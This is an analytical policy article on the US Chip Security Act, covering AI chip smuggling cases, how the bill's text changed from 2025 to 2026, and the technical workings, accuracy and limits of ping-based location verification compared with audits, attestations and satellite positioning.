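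Chips that are now restricted may also have been imported legally before the restrictions. Grunewald and Fist write that DeepSeek developed V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia's H800, another of its weaker chips for China, which Chinese companies could import legally until October 2023. The H20 was legal until April 2025, the month of the committee's report. DeepSeek could therefore have owned large numbers of both chips without any being smuggled.

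The H100 would be stronger evidence, because Nvidia launched it in March 2023, after the controls took effect, and so would Blackwell chips. In December 2025, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence for the account of how smugglers had obtained them. The committee's finding is good evidence that DeepSeek depends on American hardware, but it only weakly indicates how much of that hardware DeepSeek got illegally.

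### How the cases came to light

Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from journalists. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in China and spoke to 25 of them, and *The New York Times* found a similar number. The sellers had little reason to hide, since their trade is legal in China and they want customers. Journalists can find dealers more easily than they can find companies that smuggle chips for their own use, so they probably miss some of the largest users.

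Criminal cases provide firmer numbers, but for smaller quantities. In one case on Epoch AI's list, involving the company Hao Global, a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China. Most of the other cases on the list still rest on allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand.

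Other governments have also started to bring cases. Most known diversions passed through their territory. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia. In November 2026, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers while Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

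When investigators catch a regular smuggler, they can often trace earlier shipments through messages and invoices, but by then the chips are usually in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security has very few officers in the region and relies on exporters to report suspicious buyers.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought were likely to be diverted to China. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro. These trackers were separate devices, hidden in the packaging or inside the servers, whereas the bill would allow the location check to run on the chip itself.

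Hidden trackers can show investigators a shipment's route even while the chips are switched off, when a location check on the chips themselves would not work. But officials have to pick the right shipment in advance, and a smuggler who finds the tracker can remove it. According to Reuters, resellers in China have already searched diverted servers for trackers.

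## What would the Act require, and how has its text changed?

The version of the Chip Security Act that Warren cosponsored would make the Commerce Department require location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. House members have since rewritten the bill several times. Their June 2026 text gives Commerce a year and lets it accept inspections or company statements instead of a check on the chip itself.

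Congress may vote on yet another version of the text. As of 4 December 2026, its leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that day that it could be released within the week.

### The text Warren cosponsored

The main requirement of the *Chip Security Act*, as Cotton introduced it, is that before anyone exports a covered chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, the chip must have a chip security mechanism that can verify its location. The bill defines this mechanism broadly, as any security measure based on software, firmware (the built-in software that runs a device's basic functions), hardware or physical protection. Commerce could therefore choose, for example, a program that answers timed messages or a tracker fixed to the server. But the bill requires the product to be "outfitted with" the mechanism, so the product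 must carry it when it ships, and a yearly inspection of the data centre would not be enough.

The techniques must also be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This stops Commerce from demanding technology that nobody has built yet. It also leaves the department a lot of discretion, because the bill defines neither word and sets no standard for how precise location checks must be or how often they must happen. Commerce could arguably accept a check that shows a chip is in Malaysia but not which data centre it is in.

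Companies with export licences would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Tampering includes attempts to fool the location check. Apart from that check, the text does not require companies to look for such information, so a company that asked its customers few questions would have less to report.

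Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would also have to study whether to add further safeguards. These include workload verification, which checks what kind of computing a chip is doing, such as training a large AI model, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Such modifications could include disabling the chips, though the bill does not use the term "kill switch". For each method, the departments would have to assess the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of creating new security holes, and what a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. If Commerce found any of the safeguards appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study.

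The bill also gives Commerce enforcement powers that it need not use. Commerce may check the ownership and location of exported chips however it sees fit. It may also keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the information. That record would be the closest thing to a worldwide register of American AI chips.

This text does not mention China, and its main requirement applies equally to every foreign country. It also has no waiver, no list of measures that Commerce does not have to require, and no penalties of its own. Commerce would presumably have made location verification a condition of export licences and punished violations under existing law.

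### How the House rewrote it

Huizenga's House version of the *Chip Security Act*, also from May 2025, defined a chip security mechanism in the same words as Cotton's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, is an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces the whole text of a bill. It doubled the main deadline to a year, listed acceptable methods for the first time, and added a waiver and a set of limits. It also named China, stating at the start that illegal diversion, "particularly diversion to the People's Republic of China", was a growing problem.

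In late August 2025, Huizenga turned the draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an amendment to that year's defence bill. The text was plainly unfinished. It would have given Commerce two years to complete its study of further safeguards but only one year to report the results, and it still contained a drafters' query about Commerce's register of chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The amendment also dropped workload verification and ways to modify stolen chips from the list of things to study, although Commerce could still look at any other method it thought appropriate.

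The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 no longer required the mechanism to verify a chip's location, as long as it could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. Huizenga kept that change when he proposed the bill again on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the next defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

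| | S. 1705 (May 2025) | House draft (July 2025) | House committee text (March 2026) | Huizenga's amendment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for main requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| Accepted methods | Any mechanism that the product carries | Audits, company certifications, pings, or others that verify location | Audits, company attestations, pings or others | Same as March; Commerce may vary them by region and party |
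| Reporting duty | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Same, but from 1 year | Commerce's rule must require a report if a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce's rule *may* require this |
| Further safeguards | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Same | Commerce *may* require them | Same as March |

Negotiators were apparently still allowing a range of methods in the autumn. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, described a draft that accepted inspections, attestations or pings. The article called pings the toughest of the three.

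### From location to diversion

Under Cotton's text, the chip or the computer around it must carry something that can establish where it is. Under the June amendment, a mechanism must "secure" the chip, which need not involve the chip at all. The amendment names three methods and leaves room for others:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically inspects the site that BIS approved for the chips, or takes an inventory there. The text does not fix how often, who does it, or whether the visit has to be a surprise.
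- **Company attestations.** A company periodically confirms that all its covered chips are accounted for.
- **Pings.** A landmark server times the chip's reply to a message, which limits how far away the chip can be.
- **Anything else**, including a combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The attestation option suits large American cloud companies, which own and run data centres around the world. If Microsoft had 20,000 covered chips in a data centre in Malaysia, it could periodically confirm that it still had all of them, without installing tracking software. Commerce would have to find that the company has continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The 2025 drafts mentioned only control and operation. Adding repair and disposal makes sense, since a smuggler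 could otherwise remove working chips by listing them as broken.

The June text also allows attestations from any other entity that Commerce considers reliable, which could include a foreign cloud company. But the conditions about control mention only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign company would have to meet them.

Audits, attestations and pings all count as chip security mechanisms, but any that Commerce requires must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted. Commerce would decide what is reliable, but an audit in which inspectors only read serial numbers might fail that test, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved serial-number labels onto dummy servers.

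Commerce could also set different rules for different regions, companies and people. It might accept an attestation from Microsoft in Malaysia but demand both pings and audits from a new cloud company nearby. It could treat Norway more leniently than either. Commerce would have to weigh national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion in setting these rules.

The strictness of the act would depend heavily on Commerce's own advice. The March text, which Rehman quotes, called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment replaces that phrase with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce sends to Congress beforehand. If Commerce recommended yearly audits for most buyers, the act would probably require nothing stronger. But if it recommended pings for every buyer outside a few close allies, the requirement would be much stricter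 than many readers of the list of options might expect. Warren's doubts about Commerce therefore matter more under this version than under the one she signed.

### Diversion to where?

The June amendment defines a "destination of concern" as any country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or any other country that Commerce adds. The amendment would also require the Defense Department to report every year on how China's missile force uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips. It has no opening statement about China or any other subject.

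This definition makes the June text narrower than Cotton's in one respect. Suppose a company in Malaysia passes its chips to another Malaysian company without the required licence. Under Cotton's text, an exporter that found out would have to report that the chips had gone to an unauthorised user. The June text requires the mechanism to show only whether the chips have gone to a destination of concern, and Malaysia is not one unless Commerce adds it. Officials might therefore not learn of the transfer until the chips had left for China. Existing export rules would still forbid the transfer within Malaysia, and Commerce could still check who owned the chips.

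A chip that BIS has licensed for China, such as an H200 sold lawfully to ByteDance for a data centre on the mainland, is already in a destination of concern. Commerce could not tell from the country alone whether ByteDance had passed the chip to another Chinese company. To find out, it would need a more precise location or an inventory at ByteDance's site. The June text allows both but does not specifically call for either.

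### Which products the rules would cover

Cotton's text covers every product in the export-control classes it lists, whoever the buyer is. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a performance score of about 5,285, just over the main threshold for class 3A090. A card exported to a shop in Germany would therefore have needed location verification.

The July 2025 House draft let Commerce narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres. The June House amendment goes further by excluding products not designed or marketed for data centres, which would exempt the RTX 4090. It also excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. But it adds an export-control class, 5A002.z, for encryption products that also meet the AI-chip thresholds. Commerce would have to keep updating the definition.

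### When companies would have to report

The reporting duty in the House committee's March text is in some ways tougher than the one in Cotton's. Under Cotton's text, a licence holder would have to report once it has credible information that something is wrong. Under the committee's text, Commerce's final rule would have to require a report "whenever chip security mechanisms fail to confirm" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

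Suppose the chips in the Malaysian scheme that Grunewald and Fist describe had stopped replying to pings when they left the data centre. Under Cotton's text, the exporter could argue that this was not credible information about a diversion, because the chips might be switched off. Under the March text, the missing replies would be enough to require a report, unless someone got the chips to reply again or could rule out diversion another way.

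The June amendment keeps this broader trigger but no longer requires Commerce to impose a reporting duty. Commerce's rule "may include" one, whereas the March text made it mandatory. The June text also leaves open who would have to report, and Commerce would have to ask the public for advice on that question when it proposed its rule. Commerce would have little reason to omit the duty if it wanted the checks to work, but if it left the duty out, no one would be legally bound to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to account for a chip.

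By contrast, the government's power to demand information has grown. Cotton's text lets Commerce demand details for its register only from licence holders. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting covered chips, so Commerce could ask the data centre's security contractor as well as the exporter.

### Limits on what Commerce must do

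The House texts list things that the act does not direct Commerce to do. Cotton's version has no such list.

| | House draft (July 2025) | Huizenga's amendment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing | Commerce need not require them | Same |
| Measures that weaken a chip's cybersecurity | Commerce need not require them | Same, if they "meaningfully" weaken it |
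| Hardware | No duty to require hardware-based location verification | No duty to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware |
| Chip manufacturers | No duties for a company that only makes chips that others design | Same |
| Chips inside the United States | Not mentioned | No duty to apply the rules to them |

The June amendment makes a small but useful change on hardware. Many chips already contain hardware for storing secret keys and proving their identity, and a location check could use it. The July wording might have discouraged this, because a check that relied on that hardware could count as "hardware-based". Under the amendment, Commerce could require Nvidia to issue new software that uses the existing hardware, but the act would not direct Commerce to make Nvidia redesign the chip.

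The exemption for manufacturers matters mainly to Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the chips that Nvidia designs. Duties connected with the mechanism could fall on Nvidia, but TSMC would be responsible only for any chips it also designed. TSMC might still have to supply information, because Commerce could question companies involved in manufacturing.

None of these limits is a ban. The amendment provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch. This means the act does not oblige Commerce to impose one, but it does not take away any power Commerce already has. A separate clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. The amendment does not settle whether those powers allow Commerce to demand a kill switch as a licence condition.

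Under the last limit, an American company could buy covered chips for a data centre in Texas without needing any mechanism. The duty would begin only when someone exported the chips.

### The waiver

Tracking could lead foreign buyers to choose similar chips without it, if they can get them. A data-centre company in the Gulf, for example, might buy Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's because it does not want an American server checking where its chips are. The United States would then lose sales and learn nothing about the chips that replaced Nvidia's.

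Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce would assess every year how competitive foreign chips were. It could then issue a "foreign direct product rule", which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Commerce could waive requirements of the act only if that rule failed to solve the problem of foreign competition, and only after giving Congress seven days' notice.

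The June amendment keeps the yearly assessment but changes the test for a waiver. After consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, Commerce would have to find all of the following:

1. The mechanisms place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness.
2. They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
3. Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act have not adequately dealt with the problem of foreign chips that escape the requirements.

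The word "and" joins these findings, so lost sales would not be enough on their own. If Nvidia showed that tracking had cost it 10% of its business in the Gulf, Commerce would still need to explain why the mechanisms conflicted with national security. That may be easier than it sounds, because an administration could argue that every data centre Huawei equips harms American security, and use the same lost sales to support both findings. The third finding would be harder to make early on, because Commerce would apparently need to have tried its other powers first.

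Commerce could waive "any requirements", which might mean a single deadline or the whole system of checks. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, but would not have to approve the waiver. The text sets no expiry date for waivers.

### Penalties and costs

The June amendment would treat any violation of the act, or of Commerce's rules under it, as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. Wilful violations of that law carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For civil violations, Commerce can fine violators up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher.

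The transaction rule can lead to large fines. On 12 February 2026, the day Warren became a cosponsor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. The bureau said this was the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the equipment, worth about $126 million, that the company had exported without the required licence. By the same formula, a company that exported $120 million worth of chips without the required mechanism could be fined $240 million.

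Civil penalties, unlike criminal ones, do not require proof of intent. If Commerce made exporters responsible for the mechanism, a company that shipped chips without it could face a civil fine even if the company knew of no smuggling plan and the chips never reached China.

The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the House committee's version would create work for 10 more full-time employees at BIS, at about $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The office also expects more licence denials and a few more people facing penalties, but too few of either to noticeably affect the federal budget.

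The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold for significant costs under federal law. This covers only companies that do not need a licence and would have to give Commerce information on request. The office does not count licence conditions as mandates, since nobody has a right to an export licence. The estimate therefore leaves out what Nvidia and its customers would spend on building and running the mechanisms, which is probably most of the cost to industry.

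### The timetable if Trump signs on 20 December 2026

Commerce would have to begin an assessment the day the June amendment became law. It would compare possible mechanisms, estimate their costs and develop incentives for companies to adopt them, while consulting industry, academics and security experts. The following dates assume that Congress passes the June text unchanged and President Trump signs it on 20 December 2026.

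| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce starts its assessment | Day of signing | 20 December 2026 |
| It reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| It publishes a proposed rule | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| It issues the final rule and requires mechanisms on covered chips | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
| It completes its first study of enhanced mechanisms | 2 years | 20 December 2028 |
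| It requires any enhancements from that study, if it chooses to | 2 years after the study | 20 December 2030 |

Cotton's text would have made location verification compulsory by 18 June 2027. That is a month before Commerce's first report would be due under the June amendment, and six months before the amendment's verification requirement would take effect.

The tightest deadline is for the final rule, which is due 95 days after the proposed one. If Commerce gave the public 60 days to comment, it would have 35 days left to read the comments and revise the rule. It would also have to work out how the rule applies in countries where location records could fall under privacy laws that restrict sharing data, or data localisation laws that require companies to keep some data inside the country.

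Commerce could act before these deadlines or miss them, and the June amendment sets no consequence for a late report or rule. The amendment also adopts a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts most decisions under that law from ordinary court review, so a company or campaign group would probably struggle to force Commerce to act by suing.

Every version of the bill limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment, here 20 December 2026. If engineers developed a much better location check in the summer of 2027, Commerce arguably could not base its first requirement on it. It could add the check later as an enhancement, possibly as late as the end of 2030. So how demanding the first requirement could be depends partly on what companies can already do with the chips they sell today.

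## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

A server at a known place can send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly enough must be nearby. Researchers have located ordinary computers this way since at least 2001. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an April 2024 paper from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using the method against chip smuggling.

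### Timing a reply

A single check takes a fraction of a second:

1. A landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. Only a holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone with a matching public key can check it.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the clock when it arrives.
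4. The server checks the signature and converts the time into a distance.

The number has to be new each time, because otherwise another computer could store an old reply and send it again. It also has to be unpredictable, so that nobody can prepare the signature in advance. The reply cannot set off until the message has reached the chip, so the time always covers a full journey there and back:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

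Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds over fibre is therefore at most 500 km away (200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2). Radio and laser signals through air or space travel at close to 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 750 km. The higher limit holds for any equipment, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

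Suppose BIS licenses a chip for Singapore and someone moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal's round trip between the chip and a server in Singapore would take at least 26 ms over fibre, and about 17 ms even at light's full speed. The server could therefore set a cutoff of 15 ms, which a chip in Shenzhen could not meet by any route. A chip in Singapore would normally answer within a few milliseconds, so it should pass easily if it has a decent connection.

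Singapore is an easy case because it is far from China. The table shows how fast a reply must be to rule out other places if the landmark server is in the same city as the chip. The distances are IAPS's rough figures, except for the one to Shenzhen.

| Where the chip should be | Place to rule out | Distance | Cutoff over fibre | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
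| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A chip in Gdansk would need a very direct connection to a nearby server to meet the last of these cutoffs. The IAPS paper therefore recommends a few servers each for regions like Australia and Western Europe, and many more in East Asia and Eastern Europe, which are close to China and Russia.

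### Why a slow reply proves little

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot send it before the server's message arrives. Delay can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. If the Singapore chip takes 40 ms to answer, the reply shows only that it is within 4,000 km of the server. That area includes Shenzhen, but the chip may still be in Singapore with a bad connection.

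In this check, a fast reply is evidence that the chip is in the right place, but a slow reply is inconclusive. IAPS illustrates this with real internet timings from a server in Osaka. Messages from Tokyo took 4.665 ms each way, which put the sender within 933 km and made a location in China implausible. Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 ms each way, which put the sender within 4,848 km. A chip there would have failed the check, but the timing alone would not have shown that it was in Shanghai.

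Most replies are slower than physics requires, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are roughly nine times as far apart. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes longer than 200 ms could have come from anywhere and doesn't help locate a chip.

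The computer around the chip adds more delay. An AI chip usually has no internet connection of its own, so its reply passes through that computer's operating system, driver software and network card. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated limit. The landmark server could subtract a typical processing time, but if it subtracted 2 ms for a chip that needed only 1 ms, the limit would be 100 km too short and the chip could lie outside it.

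Engineers can tighten the limit by using the speeds that internet traffic normally reaches. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Ye, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that all but 0.04% of measured internet paths were no faster than four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum. On that assumption, a 5 ms reply would put the chip within about 333 km instead of 500 km. But the assumption describes ordinary traffic and not a physical limit, so it suits a cooperative owner better than a smuggler who can pay for an unusually fast connection.

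### Why use several servers?

Each reply places the chip somewhere inside a circle around the server that timed it. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

Suppose there are servers in Singapore and Penang, about 600 km apart, and a chip in Kuala Lumpur, roughly halfway between them. If the chip answers each server in 4 ms, it must be within 400 km of both. Either reply alone places the chip within a circle 800 km across, while the two together place it in a lens-shaped overlap about 200 km wide and 530 km long. The smaller area would help officials decide whether the chip was near the right data centre, though either circle would be enough to rule out Shenzhen.

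Ye and colleagues measured how the number of servers affects the precision of a location estimate. For 20 days in August 2026, they ran 42 servers in 29 countries and timed the replies of computers that were scanning the internet. When three or four servers had timed a computer, the area where it could be was typically as large as a circle with a radius of 7,442 km, which is nearly useless. The typical radius fell to 1,039 km with 10 to 19 servers and to 427 km with 20 or more.

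These figures leave out 11% of the computers timed by three or more servers, because the circles drawn for them had no area in common. The researchers drew smaller circles than physics alone would justify, based on how fast messages travelled between their own servers, and some computers had faster connections than that. The share left out rose with the number of servers, from 7% of computers timed by three or four servers to 36% of those timed by twenty or more. A regulator would face the same choice between tight limits, which sometimes give no possible location, and loose ones, which locate a chip less precisely.

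The method did better at disproving a claimed location, which takes only one well-placed server. Ye and colleagues tested the locations that two commercial databases gave for 113,655 internet addresses. For 6,852 of the addresses, at least one database gave an impossible location. Checking exported chips is closer to testing a claimed location than to finding a computer that could be anywhere, because the exporter has already told BIS where the chips should be.

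### How accurate have the tests been?

In good conditions, timing can locate a computer to within tens of kilometres. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2022) achieved a median error of 60 km on Nym, a live privacy network run by thousands of computers. Half of its estimates were more than 60 km from the computer's real position.

Export officials need a stricter measure, which is the farthest the chip could be from its declared site. Sheng and colleagues calculated this distance for computers that were at their declared sites, using 450 servers. It was under 100 km for about 45% of the computers and under 1,000 km for about 95%. A limit of 1,000 km would distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not Seoul from Qingdao.

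In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried the method on AI chips that they rented over the internet. One test used RIPE Atlas, a public network of more than 14,000 measuring devices around the world (*RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, 2026). A machine containing an Nvidia B200 replied to 169 of these devices, one of which they excluded because its registered position was plainly wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was. The closest device received its reply in 0.79 ms, which alone put the machine within 79 km of that device.

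The result depended heavily on having a device nearby. For an older V100 chip, whose nearest reliable device was farther away, the same method gave 270 km. In a test with only 30 devices, the smallest circle around any of them had a radius of 3,168 km. The machine was supposed to be in Sofia, but the timings were also consistent with Reykjavik.

These tests show that the timing works for machines in real data centres, but catching smugglers would be harder. Nobody was trying to mislead the researchers. They timed the machine that contained the chip and did not have the chip sign its replies with a manufacturer's key. They also judged accuracy against the location the provider claimed for the machine. An early prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips came closer to the kind of check intended under the Chip Security Act.

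Timing should be most accurate for the question that matters most to the bill, which is whether a chip has gone to a country like China. According to *WHEREIS* (2026), a study of how internet addresses are registered, timing can be inaccurate for exact positions but is much more reliable for countries. Even so, a chip in Vietnam's far north, near the Chinese border, is harder to place in the right country than one in Malaysia.

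Dedicated equipment could reduce the uncertainty. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose building a 5G radio into the same package as the chip, so that its replies avoid the rest of the computer and the public internet. What matters in their design is how much honest replies vary, because the cutoff has to allow for the slow ones:

distance left uncertain = signal speed × (cutoff − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

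On an ordinary 5G connection, the gap in the brackets was 39.28 ms, which leaves an uncertainty of more than 3,900 km. On a 5G service designed for short and steady delays, it was 2.60 ms, or 260 km. Both figures come from a simulation with a single device and no other traffic. The design would also need a private 5G station at every approved data centre and new chip packages, so it could not help with chips already on sale.

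### What does a missed reply prove?

A missed reply proves only that the server did not get a valid answer in time. The chip may be in China, broken or in storage. Even if it is working and where it should be, the landmark server may have failed, or a company firewall may have blocked the message. More than half of the addresses that Ye and colleagues observed never answered the researchers' messages, although the computers at those addresses were all online and sending messages of their own.

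A properly working chip will sometimes miss the cutoff. Rajaraman and colleagues set theirs so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass. With that cutoff, a system that checked 100,000 chips every hour would record about 2,400 false failures a day (100,000 × 24 ÷ 1,000).

The strict cutoff causes more false alarms than the one for fibre because it gives chips less time to respond. After testing it with real internet timings, IAPS suggested that chips in their declared locations might fail the check more than half the time. More servers near the big data centres would reduce false alarms, because a chip with a 2 ms connection can easily meet a 15 ms cutoff.

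A former senior BIS agent named Dunlap told Export Compliance Daily in July 2025 that location features would produce many "false positives" and that companies and BIS would waste time investigating each one. He thought paperwork, visits to buyers and a bigger budget for BIS would do more good.

His objection is strong against a system that reports every failed check, but a system can filter failures in several ways. A server can send a series of messages and keep only the fastest reply, which removes most brief delays. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 messages per check and flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of failures over hours or days.

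Rajaraman and colleagues describe a system that flags a chip when it has failed at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. A chip that stayed in the area but randomly failed one check in a thousand would have about a one-in-a-million chance of failing that many. A chip that had left the area and failed every check would be flagged after nine checks, or nine hours if the checks were hourly.

The one-in-a-million figure rests on the optimistic assumption that failures are independent. If a cable breaks, every chip in a data centre may fail its location checks for a whole day. An actual system would probably need to treat a fault at one site as a single event and ask the operator before flagging thousands of chips as suspicious.

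Officials can also learn from how many chips stop responding at once. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American computing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% each year. At that rate, the buyer of 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian smuggling case would have expected to replace about eleven a year. If all 2,400 had stopped responding within a few weeks, breakdowns could not have explained it. The owner might still have had a good reason, such as a move to another building, but officials would have known which site to ask about.

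False alarms also affect what should happen after a chip fails a check. PowerCATS, an earlier proposal that sends its timing signals over power lines, would permanently lock a chip after one failure. If a correctly located chip failed one hourly check in a thousand, it would be locked after about six weeks on average. Rajaraman and colleagues would instead pause the chip until it passed again. Under the Chip Security Act, a failure might lead to no more than a question or a visit.

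### Keeping the key in the chip

The check depends on how well the chip protects its key, because the timing shows only how far away the key is. If someone copied the key to another computer, that computer could answer in the chip's place while the chip was moved anywhere.

According to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), Nvidia did not design the security hardware in its chips to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to them. Smugglers have that access, but few have a laboratory that could extract a key, though a government might.

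Tee and Happel suggest recognising each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a key. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. On 24 rented H200s, one run of the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs was right every time.

That result is promising, but the sample is small. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a problem for a method that depends on measuring milliseconds. If the running time varied by just 1%, the variation would be 29 ms, more than the 26 ms a signal takes to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back over fibre. The program would need to run much more consistently to be usable for measuring distance.

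The landmark servers need protection too, because someone who controlled one could falsify its measurements. Sheng and colleagues designed their system to give the right answer even if some servers report false measurements, as long as enough of them report accurate ones. A smuggler with unusual network connections might also defeat some versions of the check, especially those with cutoffs based on ordinary internet speeds.

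The IAPS paper divides potential cheaters into three groups: companies that strongly want to avoid getting caught, shell companies that will spend money on cheating but want to stay hidden, and governments that do not mind being found out. It concludes that the method would probably deter most of the companies, including many of the shell companies, but would only make cheating more expensive for governments. This assessment seems fair, although nobody has tested it against real smugglers. The Malaysian scheme involved no technical skill, but it would have needed a good deal if the chips had been responding to pings.

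### How do pings compare with other methods?

Pings give continuous but approximate information about chips that are switched on. An inspection gives precise information about a single day.

| Method | What it can establish | Main costs | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | The chip is within tens to hundreds of kilometres of a server | Software and a network of servers | Low: regular messages from outside |
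| Satellite positioning | The receiver's position to within 3 to 100 metres, if the signal is genuine | A receiver and usually an antenna at each site | Moderate: reveals the exact building |
| On-site audits | Which chips are in the room that day | Inspectors' time and travel | High: outsiders enter the data centre |
| Company attestations | What the company's own records show | Staff time to keep and check an inventory | Low: nobody visits |

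Pings would cost little by the standards of the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million to develop the chip's built-in software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for servers. The server range covers 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, figures that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS. At the price the Chinese buyer paid in the Malaysian case, $12.5 million would buy 250 H100s. The estimates exclude the time data centres would spend on connections and false alarms.

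#### Satellite positioning

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. GPS is far more precise than a ping, but ordinary GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, and cheap equipment can imitate them. A receiver also needs a clear signal, which it may not get inside a data centre full of metal racks, so it would probably need an antenna outside. The position it reported would then be the antenna's, which is not necessarily the chip's.

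Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, broadcasts signals that a receiver can authenticate. The unsigned outline *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests also using these signals at data centres near the borders of restricted countries, where pings may be too imprecise. The extra precision would rarely justify the equipment for a data centre in Singapore.

#### On-site audits

Inspectors can read serial numbers, count servers and ask who is using them, but there are few inspectors. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS approved 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. About 9.3 million exports of all kinds went to those places over the same period, so BIS selected roughly one in 14,600. Officers never carried out 23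 of those checks, and BIS managers did not realise this until the auditors told them.

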